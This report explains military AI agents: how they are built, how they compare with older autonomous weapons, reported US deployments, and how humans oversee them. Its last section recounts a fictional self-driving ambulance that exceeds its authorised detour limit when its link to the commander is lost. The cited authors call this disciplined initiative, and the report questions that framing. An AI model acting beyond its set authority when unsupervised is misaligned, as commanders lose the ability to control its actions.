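# Autonomous AI agents for military use: what they would have to do, how far they fall short, and how they could be overseen

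## What is a military AI agent, and how does it differ from earlier autonomous weapons?

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, works out steps towards it and carries them out with little further direction, using other programs as tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A military AI agent is one that armed forces use for tasks such as planning, logistics, intelligence, cyber operations, steering uncrewed vehicles or operating weapons.

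Since about 1980, navies have had guns that fire on incoming missiles without a person's involvement. Armed forces now hope AI agents will be able to take an order in ordinary language and plan how to carry it out, which those guns cannot do.

The term "agent" is loosely defined. *Lost in Definition*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares leading technology firms' definitions and finds that autonomy is the only feature they share. The firms differ even on what counts as autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey counts them as rudimentary agents. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They hold that a system has more agency the more complex its goal and surroundings are, the more it does unaided, and the better it adapts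 to change.

### The parts of an agent

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) sets out a generic design for such a system, though a fielded one may look different. A harmless example shows what each part does. Suppose a bridge closes on the road between a supply depot and a field hospital, and a logistics officer needs another route for tonight's water trucks.

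The officer starts at the operator interface, where a person gives the agent its goal, watches its progress and can override it. She types that eight loaded trucks must reach the hospital before 6 a.m. by a road that will bear their weight, but she does not list any steps for getting them there.

Her message goes to the coordinating loop, which engineers often call the orchestrator. This can be fairly ordinary software. It sends the language model the goal and a list of available tools, receives a proposed next step, runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model returns an answer instead of another step.

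The model does the interpreting, but it only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a map by itself. It can produce a request, such as a query to a road database for every road between the two places that will carry thirty tonnes. If the reply lists a single road, and that road crosses a ford, the model may then request the river level, a step that nobody programmed in advance. A car's satellite navigation also finds a way round a closed bridge, but it uses one fixed procedure on one kind of data. The agent's model chooses which sources to consult and in what order, and it can take account of a condition that the officer mentioned only in passing.

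Memory holds the working record of the current task, and often also notes from earlier sessions and collections of documents that the agent can search. Suppose the agent noted in an earlier session that the northern road had flooded. If the flood has since gone down, the agent may rule out a good route because of the old note, and an officer who has just come on watch may not know the note exists.

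Tools are the programs and devices that the agent can use, in this case the road database, a river gauge, the convoy timetable and perhaps a messaging system. They determine what the agent can do, and so how much harm a mistake can cause. A mistake that would only lead to bad advice from an agent limited to reading maps can put trucks on the wrong road if the agent can also send movement orders.

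Subagents are further instances of the agent, each given part of the task. The loop might assign one to calculate fuel and another to search the engineers' road reports. In several of the military scenarios that Richard and colleagues sketch, subagents report back in ordinary sentences rather than fixed data fields, so one could report that a road is "passable" and leave out "for light vehicles". The coordinating agent merges the replies, and the officer sees two routes with timings and picks one. The chain of steps, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory. Two runs from the same order can have different trajectories, because each result affects the next step and small differences add up.

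### Model, agent and deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish between the model, the agent and the deployed system, which arguments about military AI often confuse. The model is the trained network. The agent is the model plus the loop, memory and tools around it. The deployed system is the agents together with their operators and the organisation they work in.

In the convoy case, the bare model in a chat window could only guess at a route from its training data, while the agent can look up tonight's road conditions. Whether the water arrives also depends on whether the officer knows the district, how long she has before the trucks leave, and whether the engineers record road damage in the database that the agent reads.

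Each level adds its own difficulty. Developers cannot yet tell from a model's internal workings what it will do, so they judge it by its outputs on selected inputs. An agent with lasting memory changes as it works, so the agent in use in June is not quite the one testers examined in May, even if nobody has altered the software. The deployed system includes people, and fielding an agent changes what each of them knows and who decides. So the statement that "the model passed its tests" applies only to the model, the smallest of the three levels. When a report says that "the AI got it wrong", the fault could lie in the model's reading of an order, an out-of-date note in the agent's memory, or a person's hurried approval.

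### What older autonomous weapons do

The usual example of an earlier autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships at close range. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) dates its first installation to 1980, aboard the USS Coral Sea, and describes how the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the gun evaluates a target by testing only whether it is approaching, whether its current path will hit the ship, and whether its speed is within a preset range. The crew can adjust the speed limits.

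Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears, then dive on it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and attacks them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, considers it arguably autonomous under the US military's own definition. Target recognition software has worked in a similar way since the 1970s, by comparing a sensor reading with a library of stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. In 2017 SIPRI found that such software could not learn a new signature after launch, tell whether civilians were near the target, or recognise a surrender. The one known exception on surrender was a South Korean sentry gun, by then retired, that could detect raised arms.

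Drones vary more in their autonomy. Many are remote-controlled by a pilot at a screen. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, complain that military discussion confuses "remote" with "automatic" and "autonomous". In SIPRI's survey, most of the military vehicles that navigated by themselves followed waypoints, which are coordinates that an operator had typed in. The American Triton surveillance drone could plan its own route, but a person set the speed, altitude and mission objective.

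Weapons that could attack without a person's approval were therefore not new even in 2017. Of the 381 military systems in SIPRI's dataset, 154 had some autonomy in targeting, and 49 of those could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement. These weapons fit Rickli and Knappe's distinction, in which an agentic system must have some autonomy but an autonomous system need not be agentic. The Phalanx, for example, needs almost no help but has a very narrow goal.

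Some earlier autonomous weapons already plan their actions. SIPRI separates reactive control, where fixed rules tie each input to an action, from deliberative control, where the software compares possible actions by their expected results. A landmine is reactive because it explodes whenever the weight on it falls between two limits. The European Meteor air-to-air missile is deliberative because it works out the quickest and most economical path to its target. But the missile's designers gave it one goal, a narrow set of actions and a numerical measure of success. A language-model agent gets its goal as a sentence, which may be vague, and can combine its tools in ways nobody listed beforehand. It is therefore far more flexible than the missile, and its behaviour is far harder to describe in advance.

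Some recent munitions fall between earlier autonomous weapons and AI agents. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as an autonomous loitering munition, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, and Just Security treats it as evidence that fully autonomous weapons already exist. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy on board, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The two disagree largely because they define autonomy differently. Just Security uses the Pentagon's definition, which requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS means a drone that takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to attack. A drone with a good camera and a list of target types could meet the Pentagon's definition and still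 be unable to interpret a commander's order.

### Command and control

An AI agent in an armed force would fit most naturally into command and control, the authority a commander exercises over the forces assigned to a mission. Command sets the intent and starting conditions, and control adjusts them as events unfold. For example, ordering that a hospital have water by morning is command, and rerouting the water trucks when a bridge closes is control. The definition doesn't specify who or what performs each function, so it is useful for describing work that moves from a staff officer to a machine.

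The best-known model of the process is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by the American air force officer John Boyd. A commander observes what is happening, orients (makes sense of it using experience and context), decides, acts, and then observes the result. Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage, which accounts for much of the military interest in automation.

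The Phalanx also completes this cycle, in seconds, but its orientation consists of the three tests, while an agent's is open-ended. The agent has to work out that a closed bridge matters to the hospital, that the trucks' weight matters to the choice of road, and that the river level matters to the ford. Orientation accounts for most of the difference between the agent and the gun, and for much of the potential for error.

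Boyd's cycle, however, follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who may authorise what and how headquarters at different levels deal with one another. Richard and colleagues therefore turn to a scheme by the command theorists David Alberts and Richard Hayes, which describes any command arrangement by who holds the right to decide, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An agent changes all three at once, often without anyone choosing to. Its selection of sources is a kind of decision, because it determines what information the commander can reason with.

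### In, on and out of the loop

People debating autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person can step in before the action happens. The campaign group Human Rights Watch set out this typology for weapons in 2012. Legal definitions of an autonomous weapon set somewhat different boundaries.

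Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop often depends more on policy than on engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out the entire mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, and Just Security points out that this puts the person in the loop. A change of orders could remove that requirement without any new hardware.

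An operator can also supervise different functions of a single machine in different ways. The convoy agent might query databases with nobody watching, send routine messages while the officer watches, and need her signature before any truck moves. SIPRI therefore assesses autonomy function by function and avoids calling whole systems autonomous. Annett and Giordano (2025) also argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that autonomy in particular functions does not make the whole system autonomous.

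The converse matters at least as much for agents, because a person who controls the last function may have little control over the earlier ones. Suppose the agent never queried the forestry tracks, one of which was the best route to the hospital. The officer compares the two routes on her screen and approves the better one. She is in the loop for dispatching the trucks, but she had no part in deciding which roads to consider.

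Rickli and Knappe cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran the US military used targeting software containing a language model, which proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Forces struck around a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. Even if an officer approved every strike, software had done much of the choosing. CSIS concludes that the lethal decision is moving from the munition to the software that commands it, and wants the Pentagon to count such software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator.

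A person who chooses from a machine-made list is still deciding, as long as they have the time and information to look beyond the list, reject bad proposals and ask for others. Commanders have always chosen from options that somebody else drew up, and a staff officer who leaves one out shapes the outcome just as surely as a machine does. But when there are a thousand strikes in a day, the person choosing has little time or information to look beyond the list.

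The people in the chain can also make mistakes. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to the accounts that SIPRI draws on, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a warplane descending towards them, which in Boyd's terms was an error in orienting rather than observing.

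Asking whether there is a human in the loop is therefore too coarse a question for an agent. CSIS proposes more specific ones, including whether the system generates options, routes information or executes decisions, and what it may start without approval. The convoy agent would generate options. Without approval, it would be allowed to query any database it can reach, but not to move a truck.

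## What have armed forces built so far, and why do they want more autonomy?

An agent that is allowed to look up roads but not dispatch trucks saves a logistics officer some reading, but no truck leaves until she is at her desk with a working connection. Most arguments for delegating more to agents start from constraints like these. Staffs plan slowly, jammers cut radio links, operators are scarce, and a rival might not wait for human approval.

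Most public evidence of how armed forces have used AI agents comes from the United States. By December 2026, US forces were using agents daily for paperwork and had used AI software to help choose targets in a war. The Army had ordered agents that would act without a person approving each step, but nobody had publicly reported one in service.

### Speed

A military headquarters plans through a staff of officers divided into sections such as intelligence, operations and supply. In the CSIS study *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer trace this arrangement to Napoleon and consider it too slow for a war against China. They argue that AI can merge intelligence reports, refine threat assessments and recommend actions, so that decisions take minutes instead of days.

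The study compares three designs for a smaller staff that works with agents. According to Defense One (2025), the scenarios included Chinese missile strikes on military centres and an invasion across the Taiwan Strait. In the design that did best, the Adaptive Staff, agents keep revising the plan as data arrive, officers respond to the revisions, and the commander gets several options. Jensen and Strohmeyer still want experienced officers on hand to verify recommendations and to take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's AI office supported their study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Pentagon.

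*Agentic Warfare Is Here* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) describes how agents might test a war plan against new data overnight and have recommended changes ready for officers in the morning. It contrasts this with Western decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, made a bolder claim. He told a conference that an agent could finish work in two days that had taken an analytics support officer six months, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). The article does not describe the task or how well the agent did it.

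Faster planning helps most where planning takes up most of an operation's time. Suppose an operation runs on a 72-hour cycle, with 24 hours for staff to plan and 48 to move fuel, crews and aircraft. If agents cut the planning to five minutes, the cycle still takes about 48 hours, so planning is hundreds of times faster but the operation is only one and a half times as fast. The gain is much larger where little has to move, as in defending a computer network, or where aircraft are already in the air waiting for a target.

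The claim also depends on the plans being good. An article in Military Strategy Magazine says the case for agentic staffs rests on two premises, that language models are suitable for planning whole campaigns and that a staff built only on such models can handle both the art of war (judgement) and the science (calculation). Saving time doesn't show that either premise is true.

Faster targeting does not correct errors in the underlying data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Whether AI contributed is unclear, and officials have blamed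 human error. But software using the same maps would repeat the mistake, and the faster it produced a target, the less time people would have to notice that the maps were out of date.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that humans and machines both make mistakes when they work alone, and that a good team of the two would catch more of them. That is plausible if the person has time to check, but checking reduces the time saved.

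### Jamming

The pilot of an ordinary drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer that drowns out the signal cuts off the video, the controls, or both, often in the last seconds, when the drone is low and close to the enemy.

Both sides in Ukraine have responded by having software on the drone control the final part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the screen. The software then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot drops. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These drones are in use, and a person approves only the choice of target.

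These weapons are not agents in the full sense, because they have only one task left once they have locked on to a target. Russia's V2U can reportedly also find its own target, but its job is still narrow.

Some officers would extend the argument from drones to whole headquarters. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to attack American decision networks with cyber operations, electronic warfare and long-range missiles, so that a commander might lose contact with subordinates for hours. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) calls for agents that keep working within a commander's intent when they cannot reach the commander, as armed forces already ask junior officers to do under mission command. Nichols's evidence comes from a low-stakes hobby project, in which an agent that misreads its orders overpays for hardware. Dozens of agents, running on six graphics cards and a stack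 of small computers in a Maryland basement, look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before scalpers do.

Jamming also works against the agents. The largest language models run in data centres, so an agent that relies on one loses its model when it loses its link. Nichols proposes that units run models on their own machines, which usually means using smaller models. Even Scale AI, which sells agents to the military, advises in a paper on doctrine that the richer uses are realistic now only in connected headquarters. The company recommends narrower tools with clear fallback modes where the enemy is disrupting communications.

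Jamming that prevents a person from steering a machine also prevents them from stopping it. This matters less for a drone with ten seconds left to fly than for an agent with a day's work ahead of it. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to automate guidance in the last stretch of a flight, but a much weaker reason to give autonomy to an agent that plans.

### Too few people

A force that buys a thousand cheap drones has to train about a thousand pilots if each drone needs its own. Software that does the flying might let one operator manage dozens of drones, with only the strikes left to approve.

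A similar argument applies to office work. Glassman, a speaker at a federal technology conference, linked the Pentagon's interest in agents to its Deferred Resignation Program, under which many civilian staff left (DefenseScoop, 2026). "We lost some really, really good people," Glassman said, adding that the pressure on staff numbers was not going away.

Agents reduce the work of flying and drafting but add the work of checking. If twenty drones each find a possible target in the same minute, one operator has three seconds to check each target. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published in 2025 by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, asks whether human control is meaningful when a person supervises a fleet but cannot intervene in time. Agents used for office work are also hard to supervise. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target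 options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official says that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

### A rival may do it first

Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer make the most sweeping version of the argument from rivalry. They believe that the first country to master agents will have an overwhelming advantage at every level of war, and that once an adversary's agents reach general intelligence, the West will be unable to catch up. They disclose that two of them are executives at Scale AI and have a commercial interest in the matter.

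Officials make a milder version of the case. Andrew Mapes, then acting second-in-command of the Pentagon's AI office, said the military was in a "race" and could no longer take five to ten years to bring in something new. A colleague, Robert Malpass, said, "I'm on team 'Go Fast.'" Both remarks appear in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

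The rhetoric about China goes further than the public evidence. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", which shows intent. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open language model Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions. ChatBIT was a research project, and more a chatbot than an agent. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer name China as the competitor but do not cite a single Chinese agent. China discloses little about its forces, so it may well have more than this, but an argument that it is about to win should rest on some knowledge of what it has.

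Project Ploughshares disputes that agentic warfare is inevitable. It argues that governments can shape whether and how agents are adopted, and warns that racing produces systems nobody fully understands, in settings nobody fully controls. The case for racing also depends on the agents working. If they don't, the first country to rely on them acquires a weakness before its rivals do. An Army official seeking agents to defend the service's networks had the same worry. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," the official says in Lawrence (2026), *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

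The argument for more autonomy is strongest in cyber defence, where the attacker sets the pace. If an attacker's agents try thousands of ways into a network overnight, a team that reviews every alert by hand in the morning will respond too late. Army officials say that adversaries are now using the technology against the United States, but they have not given details in public to support the claim.

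### Agents for paperwork

The most widely used military agents write drafts. GenAI.mil, a secure website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT and Grok.

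In spring 2026 the site gained a tool that builds an agent from a description in ordinary language. Staff used it to make more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. Popular ones draft reports on the lessons of an exercise, or "staff estimates" of what an operation would require. Others describe images or analyse financial data. By June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) counted hundreds of thousands of agents.

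The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do. Breaking Defense reported 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is an average of about eleven sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands, many of the others must have been used only a few times before their makers abandoned them.

These agents are in service but authorised only for unclassified work. A person is meant to review each draft before submitting it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that use on classified and top secret networks would follow.

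### Choosing targets

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, began in 2017 as a project to spot militants' hideouts in drone video. It now combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources in one picture of the battlefield. Against Iran, it proposed and ranked targets. According to Klare, it also suggested which unit should strike and with what weapon, and drew up new lists once damage reports came in. An officer could select a target and a way to attack it by clicking on a screen.

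US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Peak daily use of Maven, measured in the fragments of text its language models process, rose more than fortyfold over the previous month. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this activity had produced. Maven is plainly in use in war, and officers supposedly review every target before a strike, but the published figures don't show how many of its proposals they rejected or how many were wrong.

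Maven is mainly a decision-support tool, although users can build simple agents inside it. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is built around agents. They are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are taking part.

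The Department of War's official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. However, CDAO's projects page gives the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The two statements are compatible if a person approves the strike and agents do most of what comes before and after. Agent Network is best regarded as launched but unproven, because the announcement gives no results and describes testing and most of the benefits in the future tense.

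### Cyber operations

US Army Cyber Command has gone furthest towards treating agents as members of a team. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, initially about a dozen people, to build agents for particular jobs such as data engineer or network analyst. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents first train in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a working environment. They then move into the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where human operators check their work and retrain them before the next task. The task force has now planned an entire cyber protection team made up of agents.

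Eubank says that a human is in the loop for all of this work for now and that no agent has strayed. A board within the command decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised, and Eubank expects to loosen the restrictions step by step. This trial is on a live network and is one of the few cases where a force has explained how it decides to give an agent more freedom, though it has not said what score or record the board requires.

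Project Griffin, a separate Army effort, starts closer to full automation. Its agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. In October 2026, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology as contractors from more than a hundred submissions (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

Army Cyber Command tells potential contractors that the ECHOTRIBBLE programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to documents obtained by Biddle (2026) in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. The software would move from device to device through an adversary's network, find its target and "neutralize" it, which could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently. The command's public slides include an example in which the software copies itself from a laptop to other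 devices nearby.

A person would set the triggers that determine what the agents attack and where. Under the public requirement, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" after that, including on systems with no connection to any outside network. Nobody could approve individual steps on such a system, because no message could get in or out. The argument for autonomy is the same as with jamming, except that the Army would know in advance that it could not contact the agent.

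Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worries less about the agent's target than about the systems it might damage on the way there. He asks whether an agent going after an adversary who is working through an American water utility's computers would take down the utility too. The Army did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.

ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan, though the US Army has chosen a bidder. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reconstructs the timetable from public records: 65 companies submitted papers, five gave presentations, and the Army selected one on 8 October. The slides scheduled a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after work was due to start. No contract was in place by mid-October, so six months of work would last into spring 2027.

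In the same month, one command reported that every agent it runs has a human in the loop and picked a supplier for agents that would have almost no human involvement. These don't contradict each other, because Eubank was describing current practice and ECHOTRIBBLE is a requirement for the future, but they show how much more autonomy the command hopes to give its agents.

### Aircraft, drones and a new command

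European forces are testing autonomy too. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, had flown a Gripen E fighter in three test flights. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft through long-range combat exercises and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire, but the decision to shoot stayed with the pilot. Centaur learned by practising in simulators and is not built on a language model, so it is an agent only in an older and narrower sense.

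The largest organisational step so far is the US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It is to be led by a four-star officer and is meant to bring together the armed services' scattered drone efforts. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability, when it can begin its basic work, by 1 October 2027.

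The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The mission statement covers cost, scale and adaptation, but not which decisions people will still make. Creating the command requires an act of Congress, and the officials in charge are due to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December 2026. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if no legislation follows.

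## What would an agent have to do well in a military operation?

Proposals for military agents tend to be lists of jobs. In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, a 2024 Belfer Center essay, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey propose that agents recommend where to position forces, rank targets, foresee shortages of fuel and ammunition, play the enemy, and write the orders that follow from a plan. The list sets no standard for any of these jobs, so it can't be used to judge whether an agent does them well. Foreseeing shortages, for example, can be tested only once the requirement includes numbers. The agent might have to warn the supply officer at least two days before any unit runs low on fuel, with no more than one warning in ten being false.

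### Five command tasks

Richard and colleagues describe five command tasks in enough detail to show what doing them badly would look like. In one, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. It merges reports from ship radar, patrol aircraft, underwater sensors and allies, chooses which source to query next to fill a gap, and keeps the picture current as one watch of officers relieves another. In another, a planning agent keeps producing and revising options for achieving a campaign's objective. In a third, a coordination agent turns strategic direction into specific guidance for lower units and passes up local developments that need a senior decision.

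The coalition task is the most complicated politically. Each country runs its own agent under its own rules of engagement (a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may use force), secrecy rules and chain of approval. Another agent combines the national agents' reports. In the fifth task, force allocation, an agent tracks which units are ready, damaged or newly arrived and proposes where each should go.

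None of these agents fires a weapon, and most only advise. But the coordination agent changes priorities and reassigns resources without being asked.

### A plan, step by step

Suppose a commander wants a port open to relief ships within ten days, but an enemy missile battery on the coast can hit ships on the usual approach. The planning agent divides the problem among three subagents. One models how much fuel and ammunition the force will use and when more can arrive. Another models options for striking the battery. The third models intelligence collection, meaning which drones and satellites should observe which areas, and when.

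The strike subagent recommends attacking on day two, before the battery moves. The supply subagent reports that the aircraft won't have enough fuel until day four, when a tanker docks. The collection subagent can deliver clear images of the site on day three. Each answer may be correct, but a strike on day two would use aircraft without enough fuel, a day before anyone has confirmed where the battery is.

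Richard and colleagues warn that subagents can each return a valid result while assuming different timelines or different positions for the same forces. The conflict appears only when the coordinating agent merges the results. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to one another. An agent that takes over the merging removes that check unless it compares the assumptions itself.

Here the agent would have to rework the options to fit one set of dates. It might offer a strike on the battery on day four, after the images and the fuel have arrived. It might also offer an option that leaves the battery alone and brings the ships in by a longer route outside its range. If a storm then delays the tanker, the agent should reschedule the strike without being asked and tell the commander why.

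As in the Adaptive Staff, the commander would choose from several options, which helps only if the options differ in kind. Three versions of the day-four strike would give the commander much less choice than a strike and a detour. The commander also has to weigh the options properly. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, Jensen warns that many untrained users treat a model as a substitute for thinking.

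### Eight criteria

Richard and colleagues use eight criteria, from the quality of information to coordinated action, to judge whether command and control is working. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the port plan.

| Criterion | What it measures | A check on the port plan |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Whether the picture of the operation is accurate, complete and relevant | Is the battery where the plan puts it? |
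| Situational awareness | Whether the commander's understanding is accurate and current | Does the commander know that the tanker is late? |
| Understanding | Whether people interpret the implications correctly | Has anyone worked out that a late tanker delays the strike? |
| Shared awareness | Whether different watches, levels and partners have a consistent picture | Do the naval and air staffs have the same date for the strike? |
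| Decision quality | Whether decisions are appropriate and correct | Would experienced planners with the same facts call the choice sound? |
| Decision timeliness | Whether decisions come within the time required | Did the commander choose before the crews had to prepare? |
| Synchronisation | Whether actions and resources fit together | Do the images and fuel arrive before the aircraft leave? |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Whether operators rely on the system as much as its performance deserves, and can override it | Do officers reject the bad options and accept the good ones? |

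Several of these criteria apply to people rather than software, so an agent can produce an excellent picture of the situation and still leave the command worse off. The criteria also apply to commands without agents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy fighters over the Red Sea and shot one down, though its crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation, which found failures against most of the eight criteria.

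The information was poor because the data link between ships and jets had failed for about three hours that evening, and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had been faulty for weeks. The units also lacked shared awareness, as planners had not sent the air defence briefing to all of them. Observers on the cruiser thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report that something was wrong, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

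Investigators mainly blamed the ship's captain, but they also found that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). An agent that cross-checked the tracks might have prevented the mistake. But if the agent had been wrong, a crew that trusted it as much as it trusted the data link would still have fired.

### A true picture from missing and faked data

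All five tasks depend on knowing what is in the area, and an enemy will try to prevent that. The available data can be very incomplete, as it was in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Ships normally broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). On 21 April, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026), the ship-tracking company Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, but only 74 were broadcasting, so an agent that relied on AIS alone would have missed three-quarters of them.

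Some of the ships that did broadcast were sending false positions, because transmitters on shore were imitating GPS satellites and making the ships' receivers calculate the wrong location. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys explains that a ship's AIS beacon takes its position from the same GPS receiver, so stations along the coast pick up the error and it appears on other ships' screens. An agent that counted reports would treat repeated copies of one error as independent confirmations.

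Experienced crews notice the deception because the false tracks often run in circles over dry land, and the crews then rely on binoculars and on radar that does not use GPS. An agent likewise needs sources that fail for different reasons, a record of where each report came from, and a way to mark a contact as unknown. Humphreys suspects that the circles are just the default setting of cheap equipment. A more careful enemy could fake a plausible course, and an agent that has only learned to reject circles would not be ready for that.

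The maritime agent in Richard and colleagues' scenario also chooses which sources to query, based on its own estimate of where its information has gaps. Nobody else is looking for the gaps it overlooks. Testers could check whether it overlooks gaps by hiding a ship from its usual sources and seeing whether it reports the area as uncertain or empty.

### Intent, authority and a lost link

Orders don't cover events that the commander did not foresee, so armed forces also issue a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state that subordinates use to choose their own actions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) examines how a machine might follow a commander's intent, using a fictional story about a self-driving vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital.

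The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden track through trees. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal, and must send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the travel time, which is within its authority, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the link is restored.

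Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action within the commander's intent. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and the approval came afterwards. That is hard to object to when the alternative is to leave a wounded soldier in the woods, but the same behavior would be alarming in an armed vehicle. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires such weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else end the attack or get further input from the operator. An older edition also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets after losing communications.

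The safe response to a lost link therefore depends on the system. An ambulance should usually keep going and a weapon should usually stop, while an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and needs somewhere to land. The order in the story was incomplete because it gave a limit but did not cover what the vehicle should do if it could not reach anyone. The commander could have added that, without a link, the vehicle may take detours of up to 10 per cent. That requirement would also be easy to check, since a tester could cut the link at the fallen tree and see whether the vehicle accepts a 7 per cent detour and refuses one of 12 per cent.

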